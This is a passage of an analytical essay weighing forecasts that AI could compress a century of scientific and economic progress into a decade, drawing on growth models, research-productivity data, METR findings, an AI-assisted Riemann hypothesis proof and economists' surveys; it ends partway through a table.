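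The third row covers techniques such as teaching a model to use tools or to reason for longer, and its figure is an informal estimate by Anthropic. Together, the first three rows are equivalent to using about 40 times as much computing power each year with unchanged methods.

The growth rate of human research effort is the easiest to check. It cannot have changed much since 2025, because new researchers take years to train, and even 8% a year would be tiny compared with the other rates.

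Training compute seems to have stayed near its trend, at least at Anthropic, since METR was confident that compute had not caused the acceleration. The trend cannot last indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought the largest training runs could grow about 10,000-fold before electricity and other limits stopped them. At 4.5-fold a year, they would reach that point in only about six years. Their moderate scenario for the decade therefore assumes that training compute grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve twofold a year. They still expected total AI research effort to grow at least 12-fold a year in that scenario, because companies would also have more computers to run their models on.

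The two software trends are harder to check, and combining them with METR's result gives an implausible answer. Two years' growth in one year would mean a roughly 1,600-fold increase (40 times 40). If training compute grew by its usual 4.5-fold, better software would have to contribute about 365-fold instead of the usual ninefold. Cotra's "2.5 to 3 times as fast" implies a similarly large increase, because ninefold growth compounded at that speed comes to between 240-fold and 730-fold a year. It seems more likely that scores rose partly because training concentrated on the kinds of task in the tests. Software probably improved faster than in 2025, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

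### Longer tasks and open-ended research

MacAskill and Moorhouse also relied on a trend in the length of tasks that AI could complete. METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the horizon of the best models was about an hour, and it had been doubling roughly every seven months.

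The horizon then began doubling faster, every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Starting from one hour in March 2025, it would reach about 32 hours by November 2026 at that rate, compared with about seven hours on the old trend. MacAskill and Moorhouse had extrapolated that AI would take three to six years, until 2028 at the earliest, to automate many intellectual tasks that take an expert up to a month. At the four-month rate, the horizon would reach a working month, or about 167 hours, in the second half of 2027.

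A long horizon is less impressive than it sounds, because the model still fails half the time on tasks of that length. If a project needed four such tasks and any failure ruined it, the model would succeed about one time in 16. Progress has also been clearest on tasks with answers that computers can check, but real research includes a lot of work that can't be checked this way.

METR included some work of this kind when it updated its tests in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) asked models to design new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But some other abilities were still improving exponentially.

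These are only two examples, and because time horizons are doubling every few months, failures in autumn 2026 are poor evidence about what AI will be able to do in 2028. But the failures fit METR's finding at Anthropic that AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of model training.

Research tasks that still need people could limit the speed-up even if they are a small part of the work. Suppose choosing questions and judging results takes a tenth of a research team's time, and only people can do it well. If AI did everything else instantly, the team would work ten times as fast, and running more copies of the model would not make it any faster.

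## From more research to faster technology

Even if AI multiplies the world's research effort, technology will not speed up by the same factor, because researchers duplicate one another's work and new ideas get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both problems and still calculate that ten years of AI research could produce three hundred years of progress. They use a short equation with two numbers that economists know only roughly.

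### How research effort becomes progress

Economists call the equation the idea production function:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which economists usually measure by total factor productivity. S is research effort, and α is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures duplication. If it were 1, ten times the effort would bring ten times the speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at 0.75, so ten times the effort brings 5.6 times the speed, and a hundred times the effort brings about 32 times.

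The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The paper sets it at 2.4. At that value, once technology is twice as good, the same research effort produces less than a fifth as much growth.

Steady progress therefore takes more and more researchers. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology eventually grows by 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4). If effort stopped growing, progress would gradually slow.

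### Why ideas get harder to find

The best evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which compares the pace of progress in several fields with the number of researchers each field's spending could pay for.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That pace held from 1971 to 2014, but sustaining it took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity therefore fell by 6.8% a year. The size of the fall depends on which companies' research is counted, but even the most cautious estimate is an eightfold fall over the period.

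Other fields follow the same pattern. Research on corn seed grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009 without making yields rise any faster. Research productivity for new drugs fell by 3.5% a year between 1970 and 2015, so each drug took nearly five times as much research by the end.

Bloom and colleagues used figures for the whole American economy, which include new fields, to check whether these make up for falling research productivity in older ones. They found that since the 1930s research effort had risen 23-fold while productivity growth had slowed, and that research productivity had halved every 13 years on average.

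This method attributes all growth in total factor productivity to research, which is a strong assumption. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* estimates that research accounts for only about half of that growth in the United States. Much of the rest comes from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. On that estimate, if research produced new ideas ten times as fast, productivity would grow only about 5.5 times as fast, unless the other sources sped up too.

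*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that the growing difficulty of research may slow progress only slightly once AI automates the thinking. Research productivity across the whole economy halves every 13 years, which seems slow beside research effort that grows fivefold every year. But research gets harder as discoveries accumulate rather than as years pass, so a century of progress in ten years would still use up a century's worth of easy ideas. At the economy-wide rate, that would make research about 200 times less productive.

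### Three centuries in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the effort needed for a century in a decade as follows:

1. At 1.25% a year, technology improves about 3.5-fold in a century. Fitting that into ten years takes progress at ten times the usual speed.
2. With λ at 0.75, a tenfold speed-up takes a 21.5-fold jump in research effort.
3. Ideas then get harder ten times as quickly, so effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, or about 29-fold over the decade.
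4. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives roughly 620, the source of their estimate that effort must rise 600-fold or more.

The second step assumes that effort jumps at the start of the decade. If effort instead grew at a constant rate from today's level, the early years would contribute little, and effort would have to increase about 2,700-fold under the same equation.

Their conservative scenario, in which research effort grows fivefold a year (ten million-fold in ten years), easily exceeds either figure. They calculate that technology would become about 50 times better, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress. An exact solution of the equation gives about 280 years of progress, with the first 100 years' worth achieved in five and a half years.

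The table below shows what happens if returns diminish faster, with the same fivefold growth. It assumes technology is improving by 1.25% a year when the decade begins.

| β | Fall in research productivity per year's worth of progress | Years of progress, λ = 0.75 | Years of progress, λ = 0.5 | Years of progress, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 3% | 279 | 159 | 54 |
| 4.8 | 6% | 151 | 91 | 37 |
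| 7.2 | 9% | 105 | 65 | 29 |
| 9.6 | 12% | 81 | 51 | 24 |

The forecast would hold even if the estimate of β were far off. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by 5.3% a year for the whole economy, 6.8% for chips and up to 9.9% for corn. They assumed no duplication of research, and setting λ to 0.75 makes the declines about a quarter smaller. With that adjustment, even corn would get more than a century of progress.

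An error in λ matters much more. At 0.25, even the most favourable row gives only 54 years, and there is far less evidence for λ than for β. Bloom and colleagues found no consensus on its value. Some apparent duplication among human researchers may arise because less able people enter a field as it expands. Copies of an AI model are all equally able, which would make λ higher for AI, but they might also all have the same idea, which would make it lower.

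The calculation also extrapolates far beyond its data. American research effort grew 23-fold in about 80 years, and the forecast applies exponents from that period to ten million-fold growth in ten years. Von Foerster's population equation showed that a good fit to past data gives only limited assurance that a forecast will hold.

### When thinking outruns the laboratory

So far the equation includes only the thinking that goes into research. Research also takes equipment, materials and time, and some experiments cannot begin until others have finished. MacAskill and Moorhouse test two ways of allowing for this.

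In one version, AI researchers take on the tasks they can do in parallel, until almost all that remains is waiting for results. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds the same amount to the speed of progress, instead of multiplying it. If effort rose ten-million-fold, progress would be about 13 times as fast as now. They concede that the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear" on this assumption, especially because this version leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

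The problem is larger than that concession suggests, because progress reaches 13 times its present speed only at the end of the decade. Over the ten years it averages about seven times the present speed, which gives 70 years of progress. Accounting again for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, with β at 2.4, cuts this to about 35 years.

Their other test divides research effort into thinking and physical inputs, such as laboratories and the people who work in them. Labour makes up about 70% of research spending, so they give thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs 0.3. If thinking grew fivefold a year and physical inputs did not grow, the decade would still produce roughly 170 years of progress.

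That result assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing equipment, although it takes more and more of it. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and their formula sets it at 1. If it is below 1, the scarce input limits output, however much of the other is added. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and machinery in American factories.

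If the figure of 0.7 also held for research, even unlimited thinking could raise total research effort only about 17-fold unless laboratories grew too. The table shows how much progress that would allow, assuming λ is 0.75, β is 2.4 and thinking is unlimited from the first day.

| Growth in physical inputs over the decade | Years of progress |
|---|---|
| None | 41 |
| 10-fold | 68 |
| 16-fold | 74 |
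| 100-fold | 104 |

A 16-fold rise over ten years matches MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of automated factories that build more factories, doubling their number about every two and a half years. If laboratories expanded this fast, the decade would bring four decades of progress, which is less than a century's worth but probably faster than anything in history.

The figure of 0.7 comes from factories, and research may be different. Factory workers need steel however clever they are, but a clever scientist can sometimes replace a hundred poor experiments with one good one. The disagreement between believers and sceptics depends largely on the figure for research, and Epoch AI knows of no good estimate even for AI research, where the scarce input is computing.

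### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei reaches a similar forecast for biology without an equation. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. Millions of copies run at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He then lists what would still hold them back:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells divide and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments build on the results of earlier ones.
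- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex to predict. Even extremely powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead in a chaotic system than people can today.
- People set rules and have habits. Clinical trials must meet legal requirements, and governments and patients may be slow to change.
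- Physical laws are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors before it becomes unreliable.

Amodei still expects 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are new ways to measure living things or intervene in them, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that talent matters more than luck or money. Some could have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. Amodei infers that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

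This is suggestive, but hindsight makes discoveries look closer than they were. During those 25 years the cost of reading genomes fell enormously, and biologists gained many other tools. Some of the delay may have been due to waiting for better equipment, which even very clever researchers would have had to build first.

Amodei goes further in one passage, where he is open to the "perhaps absurd-sounding" idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten years. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because experiments and new instruments need several rounds of trial and error. Heads of AI companies have rarely given serious consideration to a thousand years in a decade as a literal quantity, and Amodei applies it only to biology.

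His forecast depends heavily on how fast clinical trials can run. He argues that they are slow mostly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the Covid vaccines, which worked very well, in nine months. If a drug took about a year from start to finish, researchers could make several attempts at each disease within the decade. At three years per attempt, they would have time for only three.

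Covid was an unusually favourable case. The virus was spreading so fast that enough volunteers caught it within months to show that the vaccines worked. Preventing Alzheimer's disease is also on Amodei's list, but a trial of a preventive drug would have to follow healthy people for long enough to see whether they developed symptoms. He also predicts that the human lifespan could double to about 150 years, but nobody could confirm that by 2036. Doctors would have to rely on indirect signs of ageing, and he says reliable ones are perhaps the most important thing the field lacks.

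Clark says that drugs developed largely by AI have reached this slow stage. AI can therefore find candidates worth testing on people, but being in a trial does not show that a drug works. Until the results arrive, these drugs are better evidence that AI can speed up drug design than that it can bring patients effective treatments sooner.

Amodei's five to ten years also begin only once AI as capable as he describes exists. He wrote in his essay that it could come as early as 2026. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that it has not quite arrived. MacAskill and Moorhouse's decade likewise starts soon after AI matches human researchers, and they allow a few more years before the extra research produces new technology.

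### Mathematics, where nobody waits for an experiment

AI should first speed up the fields that need only thinking, and mathematics fits this prediction well. The most striking case is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It sets a tight limit on how much the number of primes below any given number can differ from a known estimate.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler problem towards the full one, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis.

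Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) pointed out that people still had to check that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis. Two organisations that support Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof the next day. The answer to a 167-year-old question was thus confirmed about a day after it was announced, whereas a new drug can spend years in trials.

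Human understanding has not kept up. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years. AI systems could build on the proof before people understand it, but mathematicians also value a proof for the new methods they learn from it.

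Together with the results on the Navier–Stokes problem and the Jacobian conjecture, this is strong evidence that AI can speed up mathematics, but much weaker evidence that it can speed up technology as a whole. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so knowing that it is true gives engineers nothing new to build.

Mathematics could also distort an average across fields. Suppose mathematics and similar subjects made up a tenth of all research and advanced 100 times as fast as now, while everything else kept its present pace. Average progress would be almost 11 times as fast. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's definition, ten years of this would count as a century of progress, although nine-tenths of research had not sped up. They concede in a footnote that such averages do not translate directly into productivity, partly because a sector that becomes much more efficient can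 shrink as a share of the economy.

### More papers, but not always better ideas

Economics also needs few laboratories, but AI did much worse there this spring. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared 912 economics papers written by AI with human research. Only seven (0.8%) beat the median human paper on both idea quality and execution. Weak ideas accounted for about 71% of the gap between AI and people, and weak execution for the rest.

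Nobody can check an economic argument the way Lean checks a proof. An economist also has to find a question that is both new and important, whereas the question in a famous mathematical problem is already chosen. The AI papers date from April 2026 or earlier, so newer models may do better. But if most AI research still resembled these papers, counting AI researchers would greatly exaggerate the growth in useful effort, because a thousand papers built on ordinary ideas may add less than a single good paper.

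Automating more research with AI could even slow the growth of knowledge, according to a mathematical model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026). In the model, new ideas come from combining old ones, and combining distant ideas adds more to knowledge than combining close ones. AI makes every combination easier, but it also changes the competition between research firms. Beyond a certain level of automation, firms combine ideas that are so much closer together that knowledge grows more slowly. This result comes from a simulation with formulas that its authors chose, so it shows only that the effect is possible.

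### Can simulation and robots remove the delays?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a large supply of AI researchers to help even in fields that depend on experiments. These researchers could search old data for results that people missed, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the most informative experiments. Simulations could replace some experiments in biochemistry, materials science and robotics. People, and later robots, could run many of the remaining experiments at the same time.

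The evidence is strongest for simulation. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to produce what it did in one. AlphaFold removed one long delay in biology, but it did not advance medicine by 80 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that drug designers need to know much more than a protein's shape, such as how other molecules attach to it. AlphaFold learned from shapes that scientists had worked out by experiment, and many fields have no comparable data.

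Epoch AI generalizes from cases like this. Researchers have automated large parts of their work before, with software libraries for programming and machines for routine laboratory tasks, but scientific progress did not speed up dramatically. Each tool sped up one step and left the others unchanged. A step that stays slow and is hard to replace limits the whole process, however fast the other steps become, and economists call it a weak link.

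The number of remaining weak links is easier to judge for a particular job. Epoch AI looked at 14 tasks that an American survey of occupations lists for medical scientists, and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks, which included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. Some of the other eight, such as planning studies, need no physical presence, and AI agents have become much better at long computer tasks since Epoch AI made the list. The hands-on work is harder to automate. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person".

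According to Clark, AI models can increasingly operate laboratory equipment remotely, so laboratories do not need humanoid robots for everything. Laboratories can also save time by running experiments side by side, since a thousand cell cultures take no longer to grow than one. Neither method shortens an experiment that has to follow another, or a trial that has to wait for patients to recover or fall ill. Better simulations of the human body might eventually replace some of those trials, but researchers would first have to show that the simulations were accurate by testing their predictions on people.

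## From new technology to the economy and daily life

A new technology changes the economy only after companies produce it in quantity and people start to use it. How much change AI could bring within ten years depends largely on how much work it can take over. In economists' models, growth becomes explosive if machines can do everything people do, but can stay much slower if even a few essential tasks still need people.

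### When money can buy every input

Kremer's loop broke when extra output no longer led to extra people. AI and robots that could do any job would restore it, because companies could then buy labour as well as machines and research.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, describe such an economy with two equations. With slightly different letters from theirs, these are:

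Y = A × K^γ

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

Y is output, A is technology, K is the stock of machines (including computers that run AI workers) and R is spending on research. The exponent γ (gamma) measures how strongly output responds to extra machines. The second equation is the idea production function again, with research spending in place of researchers, because money can now buy AI researchers.

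Suppose that society doubles both its machines and its research spending:

1. While people still do most of the work, γ is about 0.3, so twice as many machines produce only 23% more output.
2. Twice as much research spending eventually improves technology by a factor of 2^(λ/β). Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/β to be about 0.32, from Bloom and colleagues' work on research productivity, so technology improves by 25%.
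3. Together, these raise output by 54%. That is too little to pay for another doubling of both inputs, so growth slows down.
4. If machines can do all the work, γ rises to about 1. Twice as many machines then produce twice as much output, and better technology raises it to 2.5 times the original level. The economy can now afford more than another doubling, so growth speeds up.

Growth is hyperbolic whenever γ + λ/β is greater than 1. Since λ/β is about 0.32, γ only has to exceed 0.68, which means that doubling the machines only has to raise output by just over 60%. Accelerating growth is therefore hard to avoid once machines can replace people completely, though its early stages could still be slow.

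### What an AI worker would cost

Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate how cheap AI workers would have to be for growth to become explosive without any improvement in technology. They assume that each AI worker does as much as an average American worker, and that society invests a fixed share *s* of its output in AI workers and other machines. Output then grows by more than 30% a year if an AI worker costs no more than *s*^(10/7) × $150,000.

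They estimate the cost from the human brain, which by one best guess performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. When they wrote, a dollar of AI hardware could do roughly 2 × 10^18 calculations a year, so matching the brain would cost $15,000 per worker. At that price, society would have to invest 20% of its output, which is in line with past saving rates in Western countries and well below those in China, Japan and Singapore.

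The answer changes greatly with the cost:

| Cost of one AI worker | Share of output society must invest for 30% growth |
|---|---|
| $1,500 | 4% |
| $15,000 | 20% |
| $30,000 | 32% |
| $150,000 | 100% |

If the estimate of the brain's computing power is ten times too low, explosive growth would require society to invest everything it produces. Hardware and software have both become cheaper since 2023, which strengthens the argument, but the $15,000 covers only computing. AI plumbers would also need bodies, and factories would have to build millions of them.

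Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century. They also report that in 2021 Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrived. The estimates are further apart than they look, because only Davidson's assumes that the AI arrives. Davidson called explosive growth "plausible but far from certain", and also thought it highly plausible that growth would stagnate as population growth slowed and ideas became harder to find. Both estimates run to 2100, so neither implies that explosive growth is likely by 2036.

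### Weak links

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch because rubber seals called O-rings had failed, although almost everything else on board was working. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) uses the accident to introduce work on weak links by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Jones observes that an ordinary desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. The American economy kept growing at about 2% a year. Part of the reason, according to Jones (2026) in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, is that a person still has to decide which equations are worth solving, even though a computer can solve a huge set of them almost instantly.

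Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones included weak links in a 2019 model of AI and growth. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) summarises the model as showing that the tasks left to people can hold growth down, but that growth can still explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

Jones and Tonetti give a formula for the gain when AI does some tasks for nothing and in unlimited amounts. Suppose that an economy has 100 equally paid workers and no other costs, and that AI takes over the work of 90 of them. The other ten do essential work that AI cannot do. Output then rises by a factor of

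(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here *s* is the automated tasks' share of total costs, 0.9 in this example, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which means that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Output therefore rises only 2.7-fold, even though the tasks that made up nine-tenths of costs have become free.

Over ten years, that is growth of about 10% a year. Such growth would be extraordinary by historical standards and would pass the additive thousand-year test, but it would fall far short of the 19-fold rise needed to match a century of growth.

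The table shows how many times larger output becomes for other values:

| Automated tasks' share of costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The first two rows are examples from Jones and Tonetti. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so even unlimited free software would make the country only slightly richer through this channel. For cognitive work, they assume that AI takes over half of all paid labour. That half earns about a third of national income.

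The results for 90% and 99% depend heavily on σ, which nobody has measured well. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for how easily machines and labour replace each other, and Epoch AI's figure for American factories was 0.7. At 0.7, automating 90% of costs would raise output more than 200-fold. But these estimates are an imperfect guide to σ, because when wages rise, companies can both give more tasks to machines and change how much of each task they do.

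The 2.7-fold figure also leaves out any useful work the 90 displaced workers do afterwards. If all of them could do the remaining work as well as the original ten, ten times as many people would work on the weak links, and output would rise to 27 times its old level, enough to pass the century test. In practice, many accountants would make poor electricians or nurses, and they would need training and equipment. But some people could change jobs within a decade, so the formula probably understates the gain at any given value of σ.

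### How quickly could the weak links disappear?

Jones and Tonetti's full model lets workers change jobs and automation speed up research. They base it on American history since 1950, when machines' productivity at a given task grew at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. They calculate that if companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity by 2023. Most of that growth therefore came from using machines for more kinds of work.

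These figures are uncertain because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks companies had automated and when. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, their minimum estimate of machines' yearly advantage over people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without any acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Even in this second future, which they treat as an extreme, average income only about doubles during the 2030s.

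The dates in the faster simulation are already wrong. It starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, but the American economy grew by an average of 2.4% a year between 2021 and 2025. The simulation is more useful for showing that weak links can delay an explosion in growth for decades, even when the feedback between automation and research is strong.

Jones's critics mostly accept the mathematics but expect faster automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) discusses a version of Jones's paper whose fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040. The blogger expects AI to automate work sooner than Jones assumes, and so expects growth of at least 30% by then. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes weak links.

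Recent progress in AI partly supports the critics. Past automation is a poor guide to a technology that can learn many kinds of work at once, and AI has improved at cognitive tasks much faster than machines improved in the average industry. But Jones and Tonetti's examples of lasting human work include comforting a patient with dementia through the night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Progress in mathematics and programming is weak evidence about when machines will do these jobs. People may also prefer a human for some of them, even after machines can do them.

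### Acemoglu's estimate for today's AI

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated what AI would add to American productivity within ten years. The estimate multiplies three inputs:

1. AI could affect about 20% of the work in the economy, weighted by its value.
2. Companies could profitably automate about 23% of that work within a decade, which leaves 4.6% of the economy.
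3. In those tasks, AI would save 27% of labour costs, or about 14% of total costs.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a rise in total factor productivity of about 0.7% over the whole decade, or less than 0.1% a year.

Other economists used similar methods and found larger gains. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these studies. Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated that AI would add between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, mainly because they assumed that companies would use AI more widely and profitably. Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated 0.4 to 1.3 points for output per hour in the countries most exposed to AI. At the low end, in a model from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, AI raises American output by only 1.5% in total by 2035.

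Acemoglu's first two inputs now look too low. The 20% comes from a study of what people could do with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. AI models can now complete much longer tasks, and a model of the same ability costs far less to run. Work that was too difficult or expensive to automate in 2024 could easily become profitable to automate before 2034.

But correcting these inputs doesn't produce explosive growth. Even if companies automated all of the exposed 20% and saved the entire labour cost, which is a little over half of total costs in those tasks, productivity would rise by about 11% in ten years, or 1% a year. Much faster growth would require AI to take over far more of the economy, or to create new products and speed up research.

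*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an early reply, lists four ways AI could raise productivity, including automating more tasks and making people better at the tasks they keep. Acemoglu's calculation leaves out large gains from new kinds of work and from scientific discovery, which he did not expect to matter much within ten years. Aghion and Bunel estimated larger gains, but thought they would be temporary unless AI also automated the production of ideas. These studies are therefore reasonable estimates of what AI does as an office tool, but they don't test the claim that it could replace most researchers.

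### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect even very capable AI to take decades to transform the economy. They made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they expect this gradual change and expect people to remain in control of the technology. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

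Narayanan and Kapoor separate several stages that discussions of AI often treat as one. Researchers invent a new method, such as a large language model. Companies turn it into products, people and businesses decide to use them, and their use spreads through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in AI models need not produce a sudden change in hospitals, courts or factories. A hospital may buy an AI system in a day but take years to change who checks its work and who is liable for its mistakes.

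The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including slow diffusion and strict speed limits on AI progress. It especially objects to the idea that safety concerns could keep people from using AI for decades. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published in 2026, makes many of the same arguments with another year of evidence. It suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

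Narayanan and Kapoor have since taken the possibility of much faster AI progress more seriously. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan said that their view would hold unless there was a discontinuity, such as AI improving itself. METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace is evidence that such self-improvement may be starting, though not that it will continue. Narayanan also argued that no single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

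In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation to study what limits AI's effects. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the pace of AI progress will. They cite predictions of a century's progress in a few years as an example of a view that often ignores these limits.

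Their main evidence against rapid self-improvement is that AI does much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. That test is only a few months old, but newer models could soon do better, so it is stronger evidence about 2026 than about the early 2030s.

The argument that AI will spread slowly could hold even if AI became good at research. Kapoor and colleagues point out that many people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers, and that some rules prevent AI from giving legal advice. They don't treat these delays, or the slowness of clinical trials, as permanent, and want researchers to study whether computer simulations could replace some drug testing and how regulators could change.

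Their position is therefore closer to MacAskill and Moorhouse's than the word "normal" suggests. Both sides expect large changes and think institutions will struggle to keep up. They disagree about whether highly capable AI could remove most of the delays within a few years.

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel thinks people are adopting AI in an ordinary way so far. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk to historians in November, he called the process boring (Vinsel 2026). His view usefully counters predictions of instant upheaval, but adoption could look ordinary for years before businesses reorganise around the technology, as it did with electric motors.

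### Building AI and benefiting from it

Spending on AI can raise economic growth before AI makes anyone more productive. When a company builds a data centre, the construction work counts towards GDP that year, whether or not anyone later finds a good use for the computers.

Suppose companies in a $30 trillion economy raise their yearly spending on data centres by $300 billion. If domestic firms supply everything, this directly adds 1% to GDP. If half the money buys imported chips, it adds only 0.5%, because GDP excludes imports. If companies spend the same amount the next year, the spending adds nothing to that year's growth, because it hasn't risen.

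Gains from using AI should eventually appear in total factor productivity. Karger and colleagues report that it grew by about 1% a year in the United States over the five years to 2025. GDP growth averaged 2.4%, close to its usual rate. By comparison, the spread of information technology in the late 1990s arguably added 0.65 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

The two figures don't show a transformation, but they don't rule out a modest benefit from AI. A gain as small as the one Acemoglu estimates would be indistinguishable from ordinary economic fluctuations. The productivity J-curve could also hide early gains while companies learn to use AI. Both figures are five-year averages, and for most of those years AI was much less capable than it is now.

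Evidence on jobs is also mixed. According to Karger and colleagues, one US study found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar decline, but the decline was not concentrated in companies that had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Another US study found that employment in highly exposed industries had grown more slowly than elsewhere since late 2022, but wages in those industries had not fallen. AI may already be making it harder for some young people to start a career, but researchers cannot yet separate its effect on the whole economy from the effects of other causes.

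### What economists and forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues also ran one of the most detailed surveys of how AI might affect economic growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute and its partners questioned economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

Participants forecast how the American economy would develop, and then how it would develop in a "rapid" scenario. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, costs no more than human work, and is just as reliable. AI researchers do years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, and superforecasters gave it 12.6%.

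The table shows each group's median forecast for yearly GDP growth. The "AI experts" group combines the company employees and the policy researchers. The ranges in the last column run from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th.

| Group | 2025–2029, expected | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, expected | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
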